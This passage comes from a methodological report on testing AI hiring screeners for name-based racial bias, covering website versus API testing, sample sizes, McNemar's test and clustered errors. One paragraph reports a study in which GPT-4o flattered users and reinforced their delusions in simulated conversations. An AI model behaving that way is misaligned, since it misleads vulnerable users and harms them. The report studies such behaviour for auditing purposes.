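They first added the hidden instructions from the websites, using versions that people have published online, to the API queries of five systems. Repeat agreement on the API fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the website's 94.8%. But the accuracy gap hardly moved. The paper gives its average size, ignoring direction, as 6.5 points without the instructions and 6.4 with them. (Averaging the paper's detailed results gives 3.8 and 4.2 instead, by a calculation added here. On either set of figures, the instructions failed to close the gap.)

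The instructions had inconsistent effects across benchmarks. On BBQ, they put the two GPT models in the same order as on the website, with GPT 5.3 Instant scoring 92.4% and GPT 5.4 Thinking 91.2%. But on a sentence-completion benchmark, they cut GPT 5.3 Instant's accuracy from 88.3% to 63.0%, further from the 91.3% it scored on the website. The published instructions may have been incomplete or out of date.

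The researchers then varied the settings that control randomness and the amount of reasoning, for four models on two benchmarks. The randomness settings had no detectable effect on accuracy in any of the eight comparisons, and the reasoning setting had a detectable effect in only one. So adjusting the settings available to outsiders is probably not enough to make an API test match a test of the web interface.

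### Moderation, delusions and hostility

Other studies have also found differences between the routes, but not in a consistent direction. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared content moderation, meaning how far a chatbot refuses, waters down or hedges its answers. In October 2025 they put 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini and ChatGPT by both routes. They tried to automate the website tests, but the sites blocked their software, so they entered those prompts by hand.

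The size of the difference depended heavily on who judged the answers. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the website's answer was more moderated than the API's in 18 of the 100 pairs for each chatbot, and less moderated in nine pairs for Gemini and 13 for ChatGPT. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the counts were 42 against six for Gemini and 78 against five for ChatGPT. When two of the researchers judged the answers, the counts were only six against four for Gemini and three against one for ChatGPT. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as six to four about three times in four (calculation added here).

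Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive than the APIs, which seems too strong given the human ratings. The evidence for a difference in length is stronger. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's were shorter on the website (1,746, compared with 2,333 through the API). The study had no harmless prompts for comparison, and an ordinary résumé is much less likely to trigger moderation than a question about killing a politician.

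Kirgis and colleagues held 56 long conversations with two ChatGPT models, in which another language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They held half on the ChatGPT website and half through the API, using the versions that OpenAI offers for evaluating the website's behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 was slightly worse on the website. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per model and route.

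*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models on psychological questionnaires. The models scored lower on hostility through the API than through the websites, although one might expect the websites to have stronger safety restrictions. Because the direction of the difference varies, a tester can't correct an API result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

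It's well established that the website and the API can behave differently, but none of these studies measured whether the gap between names differs between them, and it may not. Suppose that a model gives white-named résumés an average score of 80 and Black-named ones 78 through the API, and that the website lowers every score by 4. The averages become 76 and 74, and the gap is still 2 points. This gap changes only if the website changes the effect of the name. If the employer applies a cut-off, though, a general drop in scores can still change the gap in pass rates.

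### Imitating a manager

A web-interface test uses the same website a manager would, but the tester usually removes much of what a manager's own account would contain. Webster used fresh chats and one fixed prompt, which told the model to act as a recruiter with more than 20 years of experience and to ignore any recent interactions. Few managers are likely to write such a prompt. A manager might upload several résumés at once, ask follow-up questions, mention a preference, or continue a chat about last week's candidates.

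Whether text is typed or pasted can also make a difference. Wang and colleagues had their software type the questions because one of the websites turned long pasted text into a file attachment. Typing was sensible for a comparison with the API, but a manager with a two-page résumé would probably paste it.

Memory is harder to deal with. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same prompt got different responses through the API than in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the chatbots had adapted to those users. So a web-interface test on a clean account may differ from real use for some of the same reasons as an API test. But if the tester leaves memory on, the model may recognise the second copy of a résumé, as a human recruiter would. To keep the pairs strictly matched, the tester would then need two accounts with similar histories and would have to check that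 the accounts themselves don't produce different results.

A test's realism also depends on the subscription used, because a recruiter at a large company and a café owner hiring a waiter may not be using the same system, even if both call it ChatGPT. Webster tested free versions and left out some advanced models because their daily limits made repeated trials impractical. Wang and colleagues used business accounts for ChatGPT and individual paid plans for Claude and Gemini.

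The manager also makes the final decision. A web-interface test records the model's score or recommendation, but a manager may read the explanation, disagree and interview the candidate anyway. Measuring managers' decisions would require them to take part in the test.

A web-interface test on a clean account still includes the website's hidden instructions, its default settings and whichever model the company serves there. This gives it an advantage over an API test for studying chat use, but it improves only one of the three parts of realism. An API test with hundreds of real applications could be more informative about hiring than a web-interface test with three invented ones, even for employers who use the website.

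### What testers cannot see on a website

Testers on a website usually see a product name, such as "GPT 5.3 Instant", but not the exact model version. Wang and colleagues matched each website model to the closest one available through the API, but could not confirm that they were identical. Some of the differences they found between the website and the API may therefore come from comparing different models.

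The website may also switch models partway through a test. Geiger and colleagues describe ChatGPT's rules in June 2024, when free users could ask GPT-4o about ten questions every three hours before the site switched them to GPT-3.5. A tester who submitted ten résumés with white-sounding names and then ten with Black-sounding names could have compared two models instead of two sets of names. The difference between the models could easily hide a small effect of the names. In the researchers' test of salary advice, the model version made more difference than the employee's gender.

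A newer kind of routing depends on what the user writes. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's router moves particularly sensitive conversations to models that reason at greater length, and that researchers cannot test this at scale with software. It is unknown whether anything in a job application triggers such a switch. If one name triggered a switch more often than another, the switch would be part of the effect a web-interface test is meant to measure, and an API test of a single model would miss it.

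Companies can also update a model without announcing it. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with results that a benchmarking project had obtained in August under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as challenging the user's claims. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Differences between the projects' methods could have contributed, but GPT-4o's results were about the same in both, which makes an update the more likely explanation.

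Silent updates can therefore affect API tests too. The model name in that case was "gpt-5-chat-latest", which refers to whatever version OpenAI currently provides. Some API names include a date instead, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", which Wang and colleagues used for GPT 5.4. A dated version is better for a test that others should be able to repeat, although it may no longer match the model on the website.

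Testers can reduce these problems by submitting the two members of each pair one right after the other, in random order. An update or a switch of model will then fall between the two members of only a few pairs. Testers should also record the date, the subscription, the settings and the model name shown on the screen. These steps don't reveal which version answered, but they keep a change of version from looking like an effect of the name.

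Finding the cause of a result is also hard. Wang and colleagues list nine stages at which the website and the API may differ, from how the site handles the user's text to how it displays the answer. They could hold some stages constant and vary others, but they could not observe the companies' servers or the model itself. If a tester finds a gap on the website and none through the API, the cause could be the hidden instructions, the model version, the routing or some combination. An employer who uses that website may not need to know which, but someone needs to know in order to fix the gap or predict whether it will appear in a vendor's product.

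## How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs a test needs depends on the size of the gap and on how often the two members of a pair receive different decisions. A test needs about a thousand pairs to reliably detect even the 2.12-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo, which was larger than all but one of the fourteen race gaps that Gao and colleagues measured.

### McNemar's test

The standard test for yes-or-no decisions on matched pairs is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs. If the name makes no difference on average, a discordant pair is as likely to favour the white name as the Black name. The tester therefore counts the pairs that favour each name, *b* and *c*, and calculates how often *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly.

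When there are many discordant pairs, a formula gives nearly the same answer as counting coin tosses. Each toss either adds 1 to *b* − *c* or subtracts 1 from it. Over *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin, the total averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*). Dividing the observed difference by this standard deviation gives the test statistic:

*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

With a fair coin, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, so a result outside that range is called "significant at the 5% level". For GPT-3.5-turbo, *z* = (953 − 443)/√1,396 = 13.65, which is far too large to be due to chance.

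Gao and colleagues used a version with a continuity correction, which first subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c*. The correction lowers *z* only slightly here, to 13.62, but it matters more in small tests.

### From a gap to a sample size

The tester chooses the gap that the test should be able to detect, then calculates how many pairs that requires. Each pair scores +1 if only the white-named copy advances, −1 if only the Black-named copy does, and 0 if both get the same answer. The average score is the gap, *g*. The squared scores are 1 for discordant pairs and 0 for the rest, so their average is the share of discordant pairs, *d*. The variance is therefore *d* − *g*². When the gap is small, *g*² is negligible, and the standard error of a gap measured on *n* pairs is about √(*d*/*n*).

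The result is significant if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that size, the measured gap would fall short half the time, so the test would have only 50% power. To reach 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean:

*g* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*d*/*n*)

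Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 7.85 × *d*/*g*²

The manual entry for *power pairedproportions*, a command in the statistics package Stata, has a more exact formula that keeps the *g*² term, but its results are close to those of the short formula. In one of the manual's examples, 3.7% of the men in a survey switched from the Democrats to the Republicans between two elections and 12.5% switched the other way. Stata calculates that a new survey would need 162 people to detect this difference, and the short formula gives 7.85 × 0.162/0.088² = 164.

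The following calculations apply the short formula to the counts that Gao and colleagues published. For GPT-3.5-turbo, *d* = 1,396/24,024 = 0.0581 and *g* = 510/24,024 = 0.02123:

*n* = 7.85 × 0.0581/0.02123² ≈ 1,010 pairs

A test of that size would produce about 59 discordant pairs on average, split roughly 40 to 19, and would still fail to detect the gap one time in five.

For Gemma-4-31B, a model from Google, 193 discordant pairs favoured the white name and 354 the Black name. That makes *d* = 547/24,024 = 0.0228 and *g* = 161/24,024 = 0.0067 in favour of Black names:

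*n* = 7.85 × 0.0228/0.0067² ≈ 4,000 pairs

Gemma's decisions changed with the name less than half as often as GPT-3.5-turbo's, which on its own would reduce the number of pairs needed. But Gemma's gap was also about a third as large, and the formula squares the gap, so halving the gap that a test should detect quadruples the number of pairs.

These numbers are minimums. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if the tester uses the same résumé or job posting repeatedly. Standard errors that ignore such problems are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that held for a name test, the true standard error would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one (1/0.6 to 1/0.4). The test would then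 need about 2.8 to 6.3 times as many pairs, because the number of pairs needed grows with the square of the standard error.

### Power in audits of human employers

Power was a problem for audits of employers long before language models. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2018), in *To Match or Not to Match?*, calculated that an audit needs 603 pairs to detect a 5-point gap with 90% power if employers treat both applicants alike 85% of the time, and 1,035 pairs if they do so 75% of the time. They also give 2,305 pairs for 55% agreement, but that figure seems to belong to 45%. For 90% power, the constant in the short formula is 10.5 instead of 7.85, which gives about 1,890 pairs at 55% agreement and 2,310 at 45%.

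Their own audit shows how easily a large field study can fail to reach statistical significance. They sent each of 300 employers two applicants of the same race, one with a misdemeanour arrest record. In 39 pairs the employer called back only the applicant without the record, and in 27 only the applicant with it. The gap was 12/300, or 4 percentage points, and *z* = 12/√66 = 1.48, which is not significant.

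Suppose the true gap was 4 points and 22% of pairs were discordant, as in the audit. The expected *z* in a repeat of the audit would be 0.04 × √(300/0.22) = 1.48, which is 0.48 below the threshold of 1.96. A normal distribution centred there exceeds the threshold only 31% of the time, so the repeat would have 31% power. To reach 80%, it would need 7.85 × 0.22/0.04² ≈ 1,080 employers. (The power calculations for this audit are this report's own.)

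Vuolo and colleagues find that sending unmatched applicants to different employers takes fewer applications per group than sending matched pairs when employers treat the two members of a pair differently more than half the time, and sometimes when they do so less often. Language models are far from that level of disagreement. In tests by Gao and colleagues, they gave both members the same answer in 85 to 98% of pairs, depending on the model.

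Matching greatly reduces the number of applications needed to test Gemma, which advanced 53% of candidates. If the white-named and Black-named candidates had been two separate groups with different résumés, the variance would be 2 × 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.498 instead of 0.0228. Each group would then need 7.85 × 0.498/0.0067² ≈ 87,000 applications, instead of 4,000 pairs.

### The smallest gap a test can detect

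When time or money fixes the number of pairs, the same formula gives the minimum detectable gap, meaning the smallest gap that the test would detect with 80% power:

*g* = 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*)

The table applies this to three of the models, using the discordance rates that Gao and colleagues found. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Pairs | Gemma-4-31B (2.3% discordant) | GPT-3.5-turbo (5.8%) | Llama-3.1-8B (15.2%) |
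|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 24,024 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A thousand pairs are enough to detect a gap of 2.1 points, like the one among large American employers, in a model that behaves like GPT-3.5-turbo. Testing a model like Meta's Llama-3.1-8B takes more, because its answers change much more often when the name changes.

Even 24,024 pairs can be too few to detect a small gap reliably. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 0.37 points in favour of Black names in Google's Gemini-2.5-flash, with 1,942 discordant pairs. The minimum detectable gap for that model was 2.80 × √(0.0808/24,024) = 0.0051, or 0.51 points. The result was just significant (*p* = 0.041), but detecting a true gap of 0.37 points with 80% power would take about 45,000 pairs.

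A test may need far fewer than 45,000 pairs, because a tester should plan for the smallest gap that would matter in practice, which may be much larger than the gap an earlier test found. The discordance rate can come from a pilot, as Vuolo and colleagues recommend, but a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If six of 100 pilot pairs are discordant, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the true rate, which works well in small samples, runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. To detect a 2-point gap, the full test would then need between about 550 pairs (7.85 × 0.028/0.02²) and 2,450 pairs (7.85 × 0.125/0.02²), and it is safer to plan for the higher figure.

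### When there are only a few discordant pairs

The formula for the minimum detectable gap can give impossible values when a test is very small. With 120 pairs, about a day's work by hand, it gives 6.2 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. But only 5.8% of the model's pairs were discordant, so the gap could not exceed 5.8 points even if all of them favoured the white name.

In such cases the tester can use the exact version of McNemar's test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. If five discordant pairs all favour the same group, the two-sided *p*-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063. With six it is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. So the exact test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six discordant pairs, however many pairs the tester ran. At a discordance rate of 5.8%, the tester can expect six only after about 100 pairs (6/0.058), and all six would have to favour the same group.

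The next table shows the power of a 120-pair test for a model with GPT-3.5-turbo's discordance rate of 5.81% and 68-to-32 split. The second column comes from the binomial distribution with 120 pairs and that rate. The last column is the chance that the discordant pairs split unevenly enough, in either direction, to give a significant result.

| Discordant pairs | Chance of that number | Least uneven significant split | Chance of a significant split |
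|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 29.6% | none | 0% |
| 6 | 15.3% | 6–0 | 10.2% |
| 7 | 15.3% | 7–0 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 8–0 | 4.7% |
| 9 | 10.3% | 8–1 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 9–1 | 12.4% |
| 11 | 4.3% | 10–1 | 9.2% |
| 12 | 2.4% | 10–2 | 21.4% |
| 13 or more | 2.3% | varies | about 16% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row and adding the products gives a power of about 7%, so a one-day test would miss the gap about 13 times out of 14. In three tests out of ten, there would be too few discordant pairs for any result to be significant.

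The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in at most 5% of cases. The exact version's false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, and this strictness reduces its power to detect real differences. The version with the continuity correction was about as strict.

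They recommend a compromise called the mid-*p* test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it was almost as powerful as the ordinary *z* test. The choice of test can decide whether a result is significant at the 5% level. In one of their examples, a medical study with 21 children, the discordant pairs split seven to one, and the *p*-value was 0.070 with the exact test, 0.039 with mid-*p* and 0.034 with *z*.

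With the mid-*p* test, five discordant pairs that all go the same way are enough for significance at the 5% level (*p* = 0.031). The ordinary *z* test needs only four, since 4/√4 = 2, even though chance alone would make all four go the same way one time in eight, as with four tosses of a fair coin. For a small test done by hand, mid-*p* seems the best choice, provided the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

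Error bars have similar problems in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small evaluations of language models in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. When they simulated two models answering the same questions, the usual intervals were again too narrow in small samples. They recommend Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons, and either Bayesian or Wilson intervals for a single rate.

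The usual interval for the gap fails when no pair is discordant. If a tester runs 120 pairs and none is discordant, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from zero to zero, as if the test had proved that the name has no effect. The Wilson interval for the discordance rate runs from 0 to 1.96²/(120 + 1.96²) = 3.1%, so the screener could still have a larger gap than GPT-3.5-turbo.

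### From pairs to hours

The time a larger sample takes depends on how the tester accesses the model. The estimates in the table are based on two minutes per run by hand, as before, and 25 pairs an hour for software that operates the website, which is the limit Wang and colleagues set themselves. For the API, they are based on about 16,500 prompts an hour, the rate Geiger and colleagues achieved.

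| Pairs | By hand | Software on the website | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,010 | 67 hours | 40 hours | 7 minutes |
| 4,000 | 267 hours | 160 hours (about a week) | 29 minutes |
| 24,024 | 1,602 hours | 961 hours (40 days) | 3 hours |

The website times assume that the software runs day and night without interruption. In practice, rate limits would interrupt it, and Wang and colleagues paused for two hours whenever a site's limit stopped them. Using several accounts could shorten the test if the limits apply to each account separately. Wang and colleagues used five accounts for ChatGPT, and five would cut 40 hours to eight. The tester should then run both members of a pair on the same account, so that a difference between accounts isn't mistaken for an effect of the name.

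Testing one model for a 2-point race gap is therefore feasible on a website, taking about two days with software or a little over eight working days by hand. Repeating the full API test on the website would take 40 days, and the company may have changed the model by then.

A test on the website may also need more pairs than one through the API, because the website's answers vary more from run to run. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, Wang and colleagues found that two runs of the same question disagreed on correctness 3.5% of the time through the API and 9.1% on the website. If the extra 5.6 points of disagreement carried over to hiring decisions and added to GPT-3.5-turbo's 5.8% discordance rate, detecting the same gap would take 7.85 × 0.114/0.02123² ≈ 1,990 pairs, nearly twice as many. Nobody seems to have measured this difference for résumés.

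### Numeric scores

If the screener gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the tester subtracts one copy's score from the other's in each pair and averages the differences. The standard error is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of those differences. The same reasoning as before gives the number of pairs for 80% power:

*n* = 7.85 × *s*²/*g*²

Here *g* is the difference in mean scores. The formula for yes-or-no decisions is the special case where the differences can only be +1, 0 or −1 and *s*² is about equal to *d*.

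Comparing scores often takes fewer pairs than comparing yes-or-no decisions, because scores capture effects that don't change the decision. If the white-named copy scores 85 and the Black-named copy 83, both pass a cut-off of 70, and a yes-or-no test records no difference. In an invented example with scores from 1 to 100, the white-named copy scores 2 points higher in 40% of pairs, 2 points lower in 20%, and the same in the rest. The mean difference is 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. The average squared difference is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the variance is *s*² = 2.4 − 0.4² = 2.24. The test needs 7.85 × 2.24/0.4² ≈ 110 pairs.

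Suppose the employer now applies a cut-off that falls between the two scores in a tenth of the pairs whose scores differ. The white-named copy alone advances in 4% of all pairs, and the Black-named copy alone in 2%. The gap is 2 points and the discordance rate is 6%, close to the figures for GPT-3.5-turbo. Detecting this gap from the decisions takes about 1,180 pairs (7.85 × 0.06/0.02²), more than ten times as many.

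The advantage depends on how finely the model scores. If it scores from 1 to 5, and the two copies get the same score in 94% of pairs and differ by one point in the rest, *s*² is about 0.06 and the test needs as many pairs as a yes-or-no test with the same numbers. Averaging several answers to the same application can reduce *s*. In a worked example comparing two models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates that asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

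A difference in mean scores doesn't show how many decisions would change. A difference of 0.4 points could change many outcomes or none, depending on how many applicants score close to the cut-off. The average can also hide which applications are affected. If a name only affects the scores of weak applications that the employer would reject anyway, the score test may find a clear gap although nobody loses an interview. A small average effect can still change who gets an interview if it is concentrated near the cut-off.

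Asking for a score may also change the task. A model that would say "yes" to both copies might still score them differently when it has a hundred numbers to choose from. If an employer uses scores, it makes sense to test the scores and then calculate the gap at the employer's own cut-off, though the estimate of that gap will be much less precise.

### Race, gender, job and model

All these numbers are for one gap in one model, averaged over all the jobs and applicants in the test. If the tester wants a separate answer for each subgroup, each needs a full sample of its own. Starting from the 1,010 pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo, and assuming the same gap and discordance rate everywhere:

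| Separate race gaps wanted | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One overall | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| For men and women | 1,010 × 2 | 2,020 |
| And for each of five types of job | 2,020 × 5 | 10,100 |
| And for each of fourteen models | 10,100 × 14 | 141,400 |

The test in the last row would take 236 days on a website at 25 pairs an hour, or about 17 hours at the API rate above.

More comparisons also mean more false alarms, since one test in twenty will be significant at the 5% level by chance when there is no gap. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues test fourteen models, so their threshold is 0.05/14 = 0.0036. That raises the 1.96 in the formula to 2.91 and the constant from 7.85 to (2.91 + 0.84)² = 14.1, so each model needs about 1.8 times as many pairs. Corrections like this can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which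 describes software for such calculations, re-analyses a public ranking of language models and finds that a third of the differences between neighbouring models are not significant after correction.

It is harder to show that the gap differs between two groups, for instance that the race gap is larger among men than among women. Lahey and Beasley (2018) warn in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies* that such comparisons need larger samples. If half of the *n* pairs are men and half are women, the variance of each group's gap is *d*/(*n*/2). The variance of the difference between the two gaps is the sum of these, 4*d*/*n*. This is four times the variance of the overall gap, so estimating the difference with the same precision takes four times as many pairs.

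Detecting a difference of 2.12 points between the race gap among men and the race gap among women would therefore take about 4,050 pairs. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 16,200. So if a test of 1,000 pairs finds a significant race gap among men but not among women, this is weak evidence that the screener treats the two groups differently.

Testers can save some runs by varying race and gender together. They make four versions of each application, with the name of a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. Four runs then yield two race pairs and two gender pairs. About 505 applications would give the 1,010 race pairs in 2,020 runs, the same number as a test of race alone, and the gender comparison would need no extra runs. The actual saving is somewhat smaller because pairs from the same application are not fully independent. *Analysis and sample-size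 determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) provides sample-size and power calculations for designs of this kind with any number of cues that each have two versions. Detecting a difference between the race gaps for men and women still takes about four times as many pairs as detecting an overall race gap of the same size.

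## Repeated runs, new names and new résumés

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that every pair is independent of the others. Sending a screener the same résumé with the same two names a thousand times breaks that assumption. It gives a very precise estimate of how the screener treats that résumé under those names, but almost no information about other résumés or names. To draw a general conclusion, a tester needs enough different résumés and names as well as enough runs.

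### Three sources of variation

Suppose a tester takes *R* résumés, gives each one *J* pairs of names (one white, one Black in each pair) and repeats every combination *K* times. The screener gives scores, and the tester averages the gap over all *R* × *J* × *K* pairs. If the résumés and names are random samples of the ones that interest the tester, the variance of that average is:

variance = (variance between résumés)/*R* + (variance between name pairs)/*J* + (run-to-run variance)/(*R* × *J* × *K*)

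The variance between résumés is how much the gap differs from one résumé to another. It has nothing to do with how good the résumés are, because both copies have the same qualifications. The variance between name pairs is how much the gap depends on which names the tester picked. The run-to-run variance is how much the gap for one résumé and one name pair changes when the tester simply runs it again. (A fuller formula has a fourth term, for names that matter more on some résumés than on others. It shrinks as *R* × *J* grows, but not as *K* does.)

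Only the last term contains *K*, so repeats can't reduce the other two. In an example invented for this report, the screener scores from 1 to 100, and the three standard deviations are 3 points between résumés, 2 between name pairs and 4 between runs. With three résumés, nine name pairs and three repeats, the variance is:

3²/3 + 2²/9 + 4²/81 = 3 + 0.44 + 0.20 = 3.64

The standard error is the square root of that, about 1.9 points. The table compares this design with some others. The last column is 2.8 times the standard error, as in the previous section.

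| Design | Pairs | Standard error | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 résumés, 9 name pairs, 3 repeats | 81 | 1.91 | 5.3 |
| 3 résumés, 9 name pairs, 300 repeats | 8,100 | 1.86 | 5.2 |
| 100 résumés, 9 name pairs, 1 repeat | 900 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| 100 résumés, 50 name pairs, 1 repeat | 5,000 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| 81 résumés, each with its own name pair | 81 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

Running the first design a hundred times as often barely reduces the standard error, because the three résumés alone contribute 3/√3 = 1.73 points. With 100 résumés, the nine name pairs become the main source of error. The last design uses a new résumé and new names for every pair, so its variance is (9 + 4 + 16)/81 = 0.36. Its standard error is less than a third of the first design's, with no more runs. A tester who can manage only 81 pairs by hand should therefore use as many different résumés and names as possible.

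The second design looks more precise than it is. Treating all 8,100 pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.06 points, some thirty times too small. A 2-point gap would then look highly significant, although it is barely more than one true standard error from zero.

Repeated runs are the right evidence for some questions, such as whether a screener marked down one particular applicant for her name. Only her résumé matters for that question, so the first two terms drop out. They still apply to any claim about other applicants.

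### Sending the same résumé twice

A tester can measure run-to-run variation with a same-résumé control, which is an identical application submitted twice. Any difference between the two results must come from something other than the application. The nameless résumés in *Fairness Is Not Enough* instead indicate whether adding any name at all changes a score.

The campaign group Privacy International ran this control on two commercial hiring products, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. *Humanless Resources?* describes how the group's staff opened free trial accounts as an employer, posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer, and applied to each as a different candidate with the same CV. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for this job, and from 1.9 to 3.3 for a technologist job. Manatal was more consistent on the human-written technologist CV, giving eight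 of the ten candidates 28%, but it gave one CV written by ChatGPT both 55% and 78%.

These ranges give a rough idea of how noisy a name test on Talenteria would have been. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so a range of 1.73 points suggests a standard deviation of about 0.56. The difference between two identical copies would then have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.56 = 0.79, and about one such pair in five would differ by more than a full point. (These calculations, and those in the next paragraph, are this report's own.)

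The staff also set a cut-off of 6 and resubmitted the CVs, and two of the ten legal officers scored below it. If each copy has a 20% chance of falling below the cut-off, two identical copies will land on opposite sides 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a 2-point gap in pass rates against that much noise would take about 6,300 pairs. Ten CVs are too few to estimate the 20% precisely, and the trial software applied the cut-off inconsistently, rejecting some candidates who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Talenteria has since moved from the GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, and told Privacy International that some of the results may not reflect its current product.

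Chance disagreement favours each name equally often, so it doesn't bias the gap, but it does make discordant pairs harder to interpret. In the test of GPT-3.5-turbo, 443 of the 1,396 discordant pairs favoured the Black name. Those pairs and an equal number that favoured the white name, up to 886 in all, could be noise or real effects that cancelled out. A same-résumé control would help to tell which. The control runs should be mixed in with the real pairs and go through the same route, so that the results are comparable.

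### Temperature zero

Many API tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, set the temperature to zero so that the model picks its most likely answer every time. Run-to-run variation is then close to zero, so repeats add almost nothing, and the variation between résumés and names remains.

Some variation can remain even at temperature zero. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements. When they asked an identical question three times, apparently at temperature zero, the answer changed at least once for 6.3% of the combinations of model and statement. A few same-résumé controls are therefore worth running even at this setting.

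*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing by Evan Miller of Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier answers. Doing so can turn random variation between runs, which repeats would average out, into variation between questions, which remains however many times the test is run. In one of his examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Setting the temperature to zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

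The same rounding can distort a name test. Suppose a model says yes to one application 55% of the time under a white name and 45% under a Black name, and to a second application 90% and 80% of the time. The true gap is 10 points for both. At temperature zero, the first pair is discordant and the second isn't, so the measured gaps are 100 points and zero. The test should run at temperature zero if the employer's screener does, because its applicants face those same results, but otherwise a temperature-zero test measures a different screener from the one the employer uses.

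Miller recommends reading the probabilities directly where possible. Some APIs report how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes", which gives the 55% and the 45% in one call each. This removes the run-to-run term, but only when the model answers without reasoning first. Otherwise, a few repeats give most of the benefit. In another of his examples, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering it six times cuts the variance by five-ninths. The most that any number of repeats could cut it in that example is two-thirds.

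### Clustered standard errors

When a tester uses the same résumé in more than one pair, those pairs form a cluster and tend to resemble each other. The ordinary standard error doesn't account for this. In the invented results below, each number is the white-named copy's score minus the Black-named copy's.

| Résumé | Name pair 1 | Name pair 2 | Name pair 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
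| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The average gap is 2 points. If the twelve gaps were independent, the standard error would be 0.81, and the result would be significant (2/0.81 = 2.5). But most of the variation is between résumés. The clustered standard error takes this into account by adding up the deviations from the average within each résumé before squaring them:

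clustered standard error = √[sum over résumés of (total deviation in that résumé)²]/*n*

Résumé A's deviations are 4, 3 and 5, which total 12. The totals for B, C and D are 0, −9 and −3. The clustered standard error is √(144 + 0 + 81 + 9)/12 = 1.27. The result is no longer significant (2/1.27 = 1.6). If the gaps within a résumé were unrelated, their deviations would tend to cancel and the two methods would give about the same answer.

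How much this matters in practice varies a lot. Miller compared the two methods on three standard sets of test questions. One of them, MGSM, has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, much as a hiring test might show each résumé under ten names. Clustering made its standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much information as 2,500/1.88² ≈ 700 independent ones (calculation added here). The ratio was only 1.10 for another set, but 3.05 for a set of questions about shared passages of text. That threefold increase comes from different questions about the same passage, although *evalci*, whose software automates the method, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item.

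The cluster bootstrap reaches a similar result by simulation. A computer draws four résumés at random from the table, allowing repeats, and keeps all three gaps for each one drawn. A draw of A, C, C and D gives an average gap of (6 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1.25. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the averages forms the confidence interval. The computer must draw whole résumés, because drawing single gaps would again treat them as independent.

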